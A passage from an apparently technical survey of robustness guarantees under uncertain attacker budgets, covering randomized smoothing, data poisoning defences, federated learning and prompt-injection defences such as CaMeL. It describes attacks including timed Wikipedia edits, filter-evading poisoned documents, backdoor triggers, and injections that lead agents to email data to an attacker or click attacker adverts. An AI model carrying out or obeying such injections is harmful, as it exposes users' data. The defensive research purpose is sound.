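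| Basis of the budget | What its author should state | What should prompt a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacker | What stops anyone from going further, and how much accuracy the protection costs | Someone finds a way past that obstacle |
| Likely attacker | The attack rate and the evidence for it, the cost of a successful attack, and how attackers may react to the defence | The rate or the cost rises |
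| Classes of attacker | The highest class covered, the conversion from money into examples or clients, and the date of the prices | Prices fall, or attackers can reuse existing tools |
| Probability distribution | The distribution, and the values at which the decision would change | New evidence moves an estimate past one of those values |

A review date is useful only if something happens when it passes. According to *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, the rules for DES required a review every five years from 1977. Blaze and colleagues found DES still in use in 1996, possibly more widely than any other cipher, although critics had warned from the start that its key would become too short. Under a stricter rule, a robustness claim would lapse unless somebody renewed it.

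The date itself can come from a simple calculation. Suppose that a certificate tolerates B altered examples, attackers can afford N today, and the price of altering one halves every h years. Attackers will reach the limit after

h × log₂(B/N) years.

If B is 509, N is 100 and the price halves every 18 months, that is about three and a half years. The 18-month figure comes from computing, and the prices of web domains or hacked phones may change at a different rate. The defender therefore needs evidence for the rate as well as for today's price.

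At that rate, a 20-year margin like the one Blaze and colleagues recommended would mean tolerating about 10,000 times as many examples as attackers can afford today, or a million in this case. Current certificates tolerate far fewer. Most models don't need such a long margin. Encrypted messages do, because an eavesdropper can store one today and decrypt it when computers are faster, but nobody can alter a cheque after the bank has read it. A budget for altered inputs has to hold only while the model is in service, and a budget for poisoned data has to cover only what attackers could do before the developers finished collecting it. The next retraining is the natural time to revise either budget.

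In an essay published by IFP, a US think tank, contributors to RAND's 2024 report expect AI models to make poorly resourced attackers increasingly capable. An amateur with 1,000 dollars and a few days would still belong to RAND's OC1 class but could do more with the same money and time. RAND says its feasibility ratings describe only the present. A defender who uses RAND's classes can keep the definitions but has to re-estimate what each class can do whenever a new tool makes an attack cheaper or easier.

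## What remains of a guarantee when the attacker exceeds the budget?

A budget that was large enough when the defender chose it can become too small when prices fall or a new tool appears. The proof then no longer covers every possible attack. How much of the guarantee remains depends on the method and on whether we consider a single prediction or a whole test set.

### One prediction past its radius

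A prediction has no guarantee against changes larger than its certified radius, but the attacker may fail to find one that alters the prediction, or none may exist at that distance. The guarantee also covers any change within the radius, even if the attacker could have made a larger one. If an attacker who can alter an image by 2.0 alters it by only 0.8, a certified radius of 1.163 still guarantees the prediction for that image.

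Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothing formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote alone. For any change longer than that radius, some classifier produces the same vote on the original image but gives a different answer on the altered one. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about the classifier than its vote. If the classifier is linear, meaning that a flat boundary separates its two labels, some change just past the radius flips the answer. The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so their answers may hold for some distance beyond the radius.

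In partition voting, the outcome beyond the budget depends heavily on whether the attacker knows how examples are assigned to parts. In the earlier vote, 70 of 100 models answered "cat" and 20 answered "dog", so the guarantee covers at most 25 insertions. If an attacker inserts 30 poisoned examples without knowing where they will fall, they land in about 26 different parts, about 18 of which have models that voted "cat". Even if every affected model switches to "dog", "cat" still wins by about 52 to 41. An attacker who knows the assignment rule can adjust each example until it falls into a different part whose model votes "cat". If all 30 of those models switch to "dog", "dog" wins by 50 to 40.

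In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested their defence on images whose backdoor trigger fools an ordinarily trained model every time. With a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the defended model labelled 42.9 percent of these images correctly but could certify only 24.5 percent. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 38.6 and 15.9 percent. On each dataset, the model therefore labelled about a fifth of the images correctly without a certificate, and those labels might not stay correct under a different trigger.

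*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) describes a defence that adds noise to the training images and then removes it with an image generator, which also removes small malicious changes. A certificate requires training thousands of models on differently treated data, but training one model on treated data was often enough to stop existing attacks. One attack's success rate fell from 100 to 4 percent, while the model's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. This is encouraging, but a defence tested this way is unproven, and a better attack could defeat it.

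### Why certified accuracy falls gradually and then drops

Each image in a test set has its own certified radius, so the guarantee ends at different budgets for different images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that, with smoothing, an image counts towards certified accuracy at radius r only if the share of its noisy copies that get the right label exceeds Φ(r/σ). With σ = 0.5, the required share is 84 percent at a radius of 0.5, 97.7 percent at 1.0 and 99.87 percent at 1.5. Fewer images meet each higher requirement, so certified accuracy falls as the radius grows.

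The curve then drops straight to zero at some radius. Cohen and colleagues saw this for altered inputs, and Weber and colleagues saw it for poisoned training data. It happens because the number of noisy copies is limited. Even a unanimous vote among 100,000 copies supports a radius of only about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25 that is 0.95, so the method cannot certify any image at a radius of 1.0. Weber and colleagues use votes from 1,000 trained models, which support a radius of roughly 2.5σ at the same level of confidence.

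The drop therefore reflects a limit on computing effort and is weak evidence about the model. Weber and colleagues avoided it for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an input by its most similar training examples. They calculated the classifier's vote exactly instead of sampling, and some of its certificates extended to larger radii, but its accuracy on images was poor.

Limited sampling also lowers the rest of the curve, but only slightly. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* estimates that the average loss is at most about z/√n, where n is the number of noisy copies and z depends on the accepted risk of error. For a risk of 0.1 percent, z is about 3.1, so the average loss is at most about ten percentage points with 1,000 copies and one point with 100,000.

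More noise moves the drop to a larger radius, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers the curve at small radii. The models that Hong and colleagues trained for their certificates were between 58 and 92 percent accurate on clean data, depending on the noise level. A defender who doubts the budget can therefore add noise to extend the curve to larger radii, but this lowers overall accuracy even when no one attacks.

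Recent results still leave many images without a guarantee of correct classification, even at small radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies smoothing with σ = 0.5 to ImageNet, using 2,000 noisy copies per image, and reports certified accuracy of 56.1 percent at a radius of 0.14.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much flatter curve for CIFAR-10 in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Its certified accuracy falls only from 86.1 percent at a radius of 0.5 to 81.0 percent at 3.0, while the best earlier method in its comparison falls from 69.8 to 29.2 percent. If the flat curve is right, misjudging the attacker's budget would make very little difference to certified accuracy. But the certificates are only as reliable as the method's linear approximation of the network around each image, and a network need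 not behave linearly over distances as large as the noise.

### What smoothing still proves at larger distances

The formula behind the certified radius also bounds an attacker's effect beyond that radius. At any distance r from the original input, at least a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) of the noisy copies still get the original label. The table continues the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99.

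| Distance r | Original label keeps at least | Any other label gets at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 63% | 37% |
| 1.163 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 2.0 | 5% | 95% |
| 3.0 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

At a distance of 1.5, at least a quarter of the copies must still get the original label, but that is too few to guarantee the result of a majority vote. If the system answered with the label of a single random copy, it would still give the original answer at least a quarter of the time. But at a distance of 1.0, where the majority vote always gives the original answer, this system could give a different one up to 37 percent of the time.

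A stricter voting rule makes better use of the remaining share. Suppose the system returns a label only if at least 75 percent of the copies agree on it, and otherwise abstains. At any distance below 1.5, more than 25 percent of the copies keep the original label, so no other label can reach 75 percent. The original label is sure of its own 75 percent only up to a distance of 0.83. Between 0.83 and 1.5, then, the attacker may be able to stop the system from answering, but he cannot make it return a different label. For any threshold t of at least one half, no different label can get through at distances below

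σ × (Φ⁻¹(pA) + Φ⁻¹(t)).

With a threshold of 90 percent, this distance is 1.80, but an attacker may be able to force abstentions starting at a distance of 0.52. (These figures ignore the sampling error of a real vote.) The system will also abstain more often on ordinary inputs. That may suit the bank, where a clerk reads the cheque when the system abstains, but it would suit a car much less.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label may need a larger perturbation than one who would accept any wrong label. Suppose that 99 percent of the noisy copies are labelled "swan" and only 0.1 percent "goose". The share of "goose" at distance r is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.001) + r/σ). "Goose" cannot overtake "swan" at any distance below 1.35, although the prediction is certified against every other label only to 1.163.

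### Bounds that hold at every budget

Some training methods come with a guarantee that weakens as the attacker does more but has no cut-off. One is differentially private training, which researchers developed to protect the people whose data a model learns from. Developers add random noise during training so that changing any one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The parameter ε limits how much one example can matter, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

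Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn this into a guarantee against poisoning. Start with the clean dataset and change one example at a time until it becomes the poisoned one. Each step multiplies the expected loss by at most e^ε, so after k changed examples

expected loss ≤ e^(kε) × expected loss without poisoning.

Expected loss measures how wrong the model's answers are, for example by their error rate, averaged over the randomness of training. With ε = 0.1, changing ten training examples multiplies the expected loss by at most 2.7, and changing 30 multiplies it by at most 20. If the expected error rate is 2 percent without poisoning, it stays below 5.5 percent with ten changed examples and is at most about 40 percent with 30. With 40, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so the guarantee no longer limits the error rate.

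By the same argument, accuracy cannot fall below e^(−kε) times its original value. This bound never reaches zero, but with 40 changed examples it guarantees an accuracy of only 1.8 percent.

A developer with trustworthy test data can measure the error rate on ordinary inputs, so the bound is more useful for inputs that nobody thought to test, such as those with a backdoor trigger. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) applies it to the success rate of backdoors as well as to accuracy. If a trigger would produce the attacker's label 1 percent of the time after clean training, ten poisoned examples can raise that to at most 2.7 percent when ε = 0.1.

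Strong protection requires a small ε, and a small ε requires a lot of noise. With ε = 1, the guarantee allows a twentyfold increase in the loss after only three changed examples. Many private training methods also allow the underlying privacy guarantee to fail by a small probability δ, which adds up as more examples are changed. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, 30 changed examples could add another 18 percentage points to the error rate, according to the weaker bound that Ma and colleagues prove for this case.

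Ma and colleagues also attacked two private training methods. The attacks worked once they could poison enough examples, but they did less damage than the theory permits. Either the methods protect better than has been proved or stronger attacks are possible, so a defender can rely only on the proven guarantee.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves a similar bound for altered inputs. The attacker can change every input, but the budget ρ limits the average squared L2 length of the changes over all inputs.

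The defender chooses a price γ for each unit of cost. For every input, she looks for the change that makes

loss − γ × cost

as large as possible, and we can call this maximum the penalised loss. Whatever the attacker does to an input, the loss there cannot exceed the penalised loss plus γ times the cost of his change. Averaging over all inputs gives

average loss under attack ≤ average penalised loss + γ × ρ.

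This bound holds for every ρ and increases linearly with it. With invented values of 0.3 for the average penalised loss and 2 for γ, the bound is 0.5 at a budget of 0.1, 0.7 at 0.2 and 1.1 at 0.4. If a defender underestimates the budget by 0.1, the bound at the true budget is 0.2 higher than at the assumed one.

Because ρ limits only the average cost, the attacker can concentrate his changes on the inputs where they do the most harm. An average cost of 0.1 allows a change of length 0.32 to every input, or a change of length 3.2 to one input in a hundred. An ordinary perturbation radius prevents this by limiting each input separately. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that under such a separate limit, the worst average loss equals the average of each input's worst loss. The bound of Sinha and colleagues therefore covers a more flexible attacker than a per-input limit does.

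But a limit on average loss may not limit errors much. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, a wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.5 allows an error rate of up to 72 percent. A bound for inputs outside the test data also needs an extra term for sampling error, which Sinha and colleagues leave out of their plots. They concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical uses. Their method also finds the penalised loss reliably only when the network is smooth and the penalty on perturbations is large. A large penalty makes the bound rise steeply with the attacker's budget, so the guarantee is weakest at large budgets, where a defender who has underestimated the attacker would need it most.

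### Breakdown points and controlled deterioration

In robust statistics, the breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupt data that can move it arbitrarily far. One corrupt value can break down an ordinary average, while the median breaks down only when half of the values are corrupt. The trimmed mean in the federated example, with 50 clients and m = 4, breaks down at five corrupt values, or 10 percent.

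The breakdown point does not measure how much damage a smaller attack can do, and an estimate can become useless well before it formally breaks down. If the honest values follow a bell curve and the corrupt ones all lie far to one side, the median moves by 0.14 standard deviations when 10 percent of the values are corrupt, 0.43 at 25 percent, 0.97 at 40 percent and 2.1 at 49 percent.

The nearest equivalent of a breakdown point for a classifier is the budget at which its guaranteed accuracy reaches zero, since a label cannot move arbitrarily far. With partition voting among k models, this happens just above k/2. For smoothing, the sudden drop in the certified-accuracy curve would be a poor choice of breakdown point, because the defender can move the drop by drawing more noisy copies.

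Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, also limit how badly a decision can perform beyond the budget. They study decisions that depend on uncertain data, such as how much to produce when demand is unknown. The usual method requires a decision to perform well enough only for data within a chosen set. Ben-Tal and colleagues add the requirement that, outside the set, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the data's distance from it.

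A buyer of a certified classifier could write the same kind of requirement. The bank might ask for 65 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and a drop of at most six percentage points for each additional 0.1. This would exclude a classifier whose certified accuracy falls to zero at 0.51, which would pass if the bank set a requirement only at 0.5. The bank still has to decide how steep a decline it can tolerate, which depends on how likely larger attacks are.

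### Averaging over an uncertain budget

If the defender can put probabilities on the attacker's budget, as in adversarial risk analysis, one number can summarise the whole curve. Consider an input that the model labels correctly with certified radius R. Its label is guaranteed whenever the budget is at most R, so the probability of a guaranteed correct answer is the probability that the budget is no larger than R. For an input that the model gets wrong, it is zero. Averaging over all inputs gives

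guaranteed accuracy = Σ P(b) × A(b), summed over the possible budgets b,

where P(b) is the probability of budget b and A(b) is the certified accuracy at that budget.

The following figures are invented.

| Budget | Probability | Certified accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 70% | 42.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 55% | 16.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 30% | 3.0% |

The sum is 61.5 percent. A defender who planned only for the most likely budget would report 70 percent, and one who planned for the largest would report 30 percent.

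The formula also gives the probability that each prediction's guarantee applies. A correct prediction with a radius of 0.3 is safe against only the smallest budget, so its guarantee applies with a probability of 60 percent. The probability is 90 percent for a radius of 0.7 and 100 percent for a radius of 1.0 or more. Unattacked inputs can be included as cases with a budget of zero.

Averaging can change which model is better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one cheque reader has a certified accuracy of 70 percent at a radius of 0.5 and none at 1.0, and that another has 65 percent at 0.5 and 35 percent at 1.0. A comparison at 0.5 favours the former. If the budget is 1.0 with probability q and 0.5 otherwise, the readers guarantee

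70 × (1 − q) and 65 × (1 − q) + 35 × q

percent, respectively. The reader with the longer curve is better as soon as q exceeds 12.5 percent. Modest doubt about the budget can therefore outweigh five points of certified accuracy at the expected one.

### When the attacker chooses the input

The 61.5 percent figure is based on the assumptions that the attacked input is drawn at random and that its radius is independent of the attacker's budget. Both can be wrong. For example, a forger with several cheques to choose from will alter the one that the reader is most likely to misread.

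Suppose the forger has n random inputs for each attack, can tell which has the smallest radius, and alters that one. Its label is guaranteed only if all n inputs are correctly classified and certified at his budget b, which has probability A(b)^n. With the same invented figures, guaranteed accuracy falls from 61.5 percent to 39 percent when n is 2 and to 1.8 percent when n is 10. If he can choose from the whole test set, it is zero, because some inputs have no certificate even at the smallest budget. The attacks may still fail, but there is no proof that they will.

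Budgets can also depend on the input. A forger will put more effort into a large cheque than a small one, and if large cheques have small radii, the average over all cheques is too optimistic. The defender can correct this by using a separate distribution of budgets for each class of input.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, object to judging certificates by averages over many inputs, because an average hides differences between inputs. They compared several formulas that turn the same vote into a radius and found that the best one depended on the input. The commonly used formula of Cohen and colleagues, which gives all of the remaining share of the vote to a single rival label, did best only when the top two labels received nearly all the votes. Calculating several valid radii and keeping the largest can strengthen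 certificates that a single formula leaves weak.

The average certified radius, a popular summary, can be even more misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can score arbitrarily high. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is correct on every picture of a cat, and no change to the picture can alter its answer, so its certified radius there is unlimited. This raises the average even though the classifier is wrong on everything else.

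Sun and colleagues found that training methods which improved the average consistently made hard images less robust. They matched or beat the best published averages on CIFAR-10 with methods that included discarding the hard images from training. Such a model would help an attacker who looks for weak inputs. Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the whole distribution of correct-vote shares rather than the average. Readers could then work out the certified accuracy at any radius, and the lower limits beyond it, for whatever budget they find plausible.

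Some newer certificates guarantee only an average error rate, even against attacks within the budget. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the 1,950 model runs that smoothing uses to certify a label with a single run, but allows up to 5 percent of inputs to be approved although an attack within the budget has changed their label. In its ImageNet test, the measured rate was 2.3 percent. This trade-off is reasonable if attacks fall on random inputs. But the guarantee does not hold for any particular input or group of inputs, so an attacker who can recognise which inputs will be wrongly approved can send only those.

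### Certificates that help the attacker

Wrong predictions can be certified even without an attack. In the smoothing test on ImageNet, 70.1 percent of predictions were certified but only 56.1 percent were both certified and correct, so one in five certified predictions was wrong.

An attacker who can exceed the budget may be able to deliberately produce images that are certified for the wrong label, as Ghiasi and colleagues did. In their CIFAR-10 test with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65. The guarantee then helps the attacker, because no change smaller than an image's radius can restore the correct label. Light compression or cleaning might undo a more fragile attack, but it is certain to fail here if it changes the image by less than that radius.

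A certified radius can also help an attacker. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Et Tu Certifications* that no successful change exists within the radius, so an attacker who sees the certificate knows not to search there. Their attack, which uses this information, found the smallest successful change 74 percent more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10 percent smaller. Smaller changes are harder to notice. The certificates remained valid, since every successful change lay outside the certified radius.

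*Et Tu Certifications* concludes that defenders should keep both the radii and the vote shares secret. Cullen and colleagues repeat the advice in their later paper on certification and security, which proposes showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Secrecy helps against outsiders who see only the system's answers, but it helps much less against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can calculate the radii himself. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* assumes such extensive access, although it also worked with only a rough idea of the noise level.

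A bank can keep information about individual inputs secret and still publish enough for others to check its robustness claim. It can publish a certified-accuracy curve for a test set, along with the assumed budget and the evidence for it, because these reveal little about any one input. It can withhold the radius of a customer's own cheque, which an attacker could use if the cheque reader returned it with its answer.

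## Can a system enforce a budget instead of assuming it?

All the budgets so far have been assumptions about attackers, supported by prices, surveys or expert judgement. A designer can instead build the system so that attackers cannot exceed the budget. If a server accepts at most four examples from each contributor, nobody can add more, however rich or skilled. The defender then needs less evidence about attackers and more about the system, such as whether two accounts belong to two different people.

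### Fixing the contents of a dataset

Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image to stop buyers of lapsed domains from replacing images. A hash is a short fingerprint that nobody can in practice reproduce with a different file. Anyone who downloads the dataset recomputes the hashes and discards any images that don't match. This reduces the attacker's budget for replaced images to zero, however many domains the attacker buys.

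The check also discards images that somebody has only resized or compressed again. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62 percent of those still available. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of about 2,600 images, so the developer would lose roughly 700 images for each one the attacker could replace. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would save many of the discarded images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

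Hashes protect a dataset only if an honest maintainer recorded them before any attacker arrived. Nobody had saved the original files of LAION-400M, and about 175 million of its 408 million images had changed within five months of its release. A hash made after that can only show whether a file matches the later version. Developers also have to check the hashes. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had them, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they observed. Six datasets adopted hashes on their advice, but three others released after the first version of their paper did not.

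### Snapshots that are harder to time

Wikipedia's official snapshots go through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot will reach an article, and edit it just before then.

Carlini and colleagues suggest visiting the articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a malicious edit has only about a 10 percent chance of being in place when its article is visited. This estimate assumes the attacker does not come back. If he makes a new edit from a fresh account each time volunteers undo the last one, ten edits are enough to cover the whole day.

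Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits undone from 50 to 90 percent, so a fifth as many would remain. The moderators have to be honest and able to recognise poison, which is difficult if a false statement looks plausible. An attacker can also choose articles that few people watch. Carlini and colleagues sent both proposals to Wikipedia but do not report that it adopted either.

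Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, has no moderators and no trusted earlier version to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, but they leave the details to future work.

### Why a filter sets no limit

Holding a snapshot for a day works like a filter that removes 90 percent of malicious edits. If a filter removes a share p of poisoned items, an attacker who wants n of them in the training set has to submit

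n / (1 − p).

The gibberish backdoor described earlier needed 250 documents. To get that many past a filter that catches 90 percent of poisoned documents, the attacker has to submit 2,500. If the filter catches 99 percent, the attacker has to submit 25,000. If each submission cost 0.15 cents, the average price of an image on LAION-400M's lapsed domains, 25,000 would cost $37.50. Filtering multiplies the attacker's cost, but it doesn't cap the number of poisoned documents that get through unless something else limits submissions.

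The filters that Graf and colleagues tested on web comments select for text quality and do little to separate poison from ordinary comments. About 7.2 percent of ordinary comments passed, compared with 5.5 percent of poison comments, so filtering reduced poison's share of the comments by only about a quarter.

Attackers can also reduce a filter's catch rate. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a filter for systems that look up documents before answering a question. In one test, the attacker planted five poisoned documents per question. On average, 1.07 of them passed the first round of filtering when he didn't try to evade it, and 2.27 passed when he knew the filter's thresholds and had a language model rewrite the documents. The number he had to plant for each one that passed therefore fell from about 4.7 to 2.2.

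A certificate cannot rely on a filter's catch rate measured in tests. Suppose a server accepts at most 300 submissions from an attacker, and its filter removed 90 percent of poisoned examples in tests. About 30 poisoned examples would get through if the filter did equally well against this attacker, but the certificate has to cover all 300 unless somebody proves that the filter will stop some of them.

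### Caps on each contributor

In federated learning, the server cannot see how much data a client holds, so an attacker can fill a client with mislabelled examples. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues, each malicious client trained on 50,000 mislabelled images, while honest clients had about 50. When they limited the poisoned data to 100 times the honest average, attacks on overall accuracy had a negligible effect, even with 10 percent of clients malicious. They conclude that capping each client's data is a "highly effective" defence against this kind of attack.

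Their evidence is less consistent than this conclusion suggests. They also call the effect on FEMNIST negligible when malicious clients hold about 20,000 examples, 1,000 times the honest average, but elsewhere they report that attacks with 20,000 examples lower FEMNIST accuracy by about five points. They add that the result depends on the dataset when the server uses plain averaging. A cap probably helps, but their results do not establish how tight it has to be.

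The cap also works only if the phone's software enforces it. An attacker who has taken over the phone can ignore the cap and write the update himself. The server can guard against this with norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a fixed length τ. In a round of 50 clients, one malicious client can then add at most τ/50 to the average. On CIFAR-10, norm bounding did not reduce accuracy when nobody attacked.

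Small changes can still add up. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran an attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients malicious. The model lost somewhat less than five percent of its accuracy under norm bounding and none under trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. These tests measured only overall accuracy. A cap of 100 times the average would still let one CIFAR-10 client train on 5,000 poisoned images, which might be plenty for a backdoor.

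Any cap per account also assumes that one person cannot open many accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. Identity checks usually only raise the price of an account, so the attacker's budget becomes the number of accounts he can afford.

### One vote per source

Partition voting can limit a contributor's influence without limiting how much they contribute. If the developers put everything from one website into the same part of the training data, its owner can affect only one model's vote, however many pages they publish. Replacing a page counts as one change instead of two, because the new version stays in the same part. Levine and Feizi use a similar method against false labels. They assign each image to a part without looking at its label, so a changed label cannot move the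 image and affect a second model.

Counting each website as a separate source assumes that different websites have different owners. Subdomains cost nothing to create, so the developers should group pages by registered domain. Even then, an attacker could exceed a certificate for 24 sources by registering 25 domains at 10 dollars each, for a total of 250 dollars.

Grouping by website protects against an attacker who owns a site, but it also assumes that outsiders cannot write on other people's sites. It gives hardly any protection against someone who comments on many sites. An attacker who posts one comment on each of 250 websites would reach about 92 of 100 models if the sites were spread at random among the models.

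Grouping by source is also possible without training many separate models. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes computing each source's proposed change to a single model separately and combining the proposals with a robust rule, as in federated learning. It estimates, without a full proof, how many poisoned sources would allow an attacker to manipulate the model arbitrarily. With H honest sources of N examples each and a model with D parameters, the number is roughly

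H × √(N/D),

ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. For 10,000 honest sources with 100 examples each and a million parameters, this gives 100 poisoned sources. With 100 million parameters, it gives only ten. Limiting each source to one proposal therefore protects large models less than small ones.

### From 24 examples to a number of people

Suppose that 100 models vote on a cheque digit, and that the certificate tolerates 24 inserted or removed training examples. At first, the bank can only assume that nobody will change more than 24. It then verifies every contributor's identity and accepts at most four examples from each, so any six colluding contributors can add at most 24 in total. If they only add examples, the prediction is the same as it would have been without them.

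If the comparison is with the examples those people would have supplied honestly, each poisoned example replaces an honest one and counts as two changes, so the certificate covers only three contributors. The table shows how the number of contributors covered depends on the design and on what they can do.

| Rule | What each person does | Colluding people tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 examples per contributor | Adds 4 examples | 6 |
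| At most 4 examples per contributor | Replaces 4 honest examples | 3 |
| At most 4 examples per contributor | Passes the identity check 4 times and adds 16 examples | 1 |
| All of a contributor's examples in one part | Adds or replaces any number | 24 |

The last row assumes that the vote is equally decisive when the bank groups examples by contributor.

The number of people who collude and the strength of the identity check are still assumptions. If a fake account costs one dollar, an attacker can exceed the limit of six for seven dollars. If every account requires a separate 25-dollar phone, the attack costs 175 dollars, which is still cheap. For a small limit like this, the bank needs to require something harder to buy in bulk, such as a signed contract with a person it has met.

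The cap also reduces how much data the bank can collect from the same contractors. Its 60,000 digits came from 300 contractors who labelled 200 each. At four digits per person, it would need 15,000 contractors, and a group that large is more likely to include seven dishonest ones.

Grouping by contractor avoids this problem. The bank could train 300 models, each on one contractor's 200 digits. If 200 models vote for one digit and 50 for the runner-up, the prediction survives 74 dishonest contractors, because a tie takes 75 changed votes. Without grouping, half of the bank's predictions survived only one dishonest contractor. The new vote counts are invented, and models trained on a single contractor's work may be less accurate, so the bank would have to test this design before relying on it.

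Grouping also makes the budget much easier to check. The bank can investigate 11 randomly chosen contractors instead of 233. If all 11 are cleared, it can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 75 contractors in total are dishonest. This assumes that investigating a dishonest contractor always exposes them.

### Designs that need no limit on hostile content

An AI agent may read emails, web pages and documents that anyone could have written. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material for the agent to follow. Limiting the length of the text helps little, because one sentence can be enough.

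CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restricts what untrusted text can influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program containing all the tool calls the agent may make. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values to the program, but cannot call tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and can block a tool call that would break a security rule.

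The system guarantees that untrusted text, however long or cleverly written, cannot add a step to the program. If the user asks for a summary of job applications on Slack, a hidden instruction to email the data elsewhere has no effect, because the program contains no email step.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In their test, one agent read applications from a database that contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent put the resulting summary into a message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data to the attacker. They fix this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Across five language models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and zero with the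 separate channels.

The software also has to track information correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found cases where CaMeL does not. If a program skips a step because of a secret, the skipped step can reveal the secret, but CaMeL does not mark the result as secret. They built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that untrusted inputs cannot affect what the program is supposed to protect from them, except by preventing the program from finishing or where it explicitly declares some data trustworthy.

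### What these designs cost and leave open

An agent that has to plan everything in advance cannot add a step when it finds something unexpected. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better planning may reduce it. The separate channels lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

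Losses were larger in other tests. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs on banking tasks with its security rules off and 18 with them on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a broader benchmark but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design, which lets the agent choose its next step after seeing the last result, completed 59 of those tasks but did not stop every attack.

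Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports keeping at most 57 percent of leading models' performance on such tasks. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for agents that use tools with fixed inputs and outputs.

An attacker cannot add steps to the program, but at each branch he can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The program already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advert and went to the attacker's website. The researchers tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but attacks could get past both. The attacker is still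 limited to the planned paths, but a long program can have too many for anyone to inspect them all. Four yes-or-no branches in a row allow 16 paths and 40 allow about a trillion, though nested branches allow fewer.

The values can also be false. A hostile document may cause the quarantined model to write a misleading summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. The guarantee is also of little use if the user tells the agent to obey a document. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks. In the two successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's program had declared the contents trustworthy, as the task required. Forbidding such declarations blocks the attack, but in tests with another model it reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48.

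All these designs trust the user's request, and most also trust the planning model. If the user's request contained the file path that triggers Hu and colleagues' backdoor, a planning model with that backdoor could write the attacker's command into the program, and CaMeL would treat it as part of the plan. Garby and colleagues prove that even a fully compromised planning model must obey the rules built into the tools, as long as its program doesn't declare untrusted data trustworthy. Protection then depends on whether those rules forbid the attacker's command.
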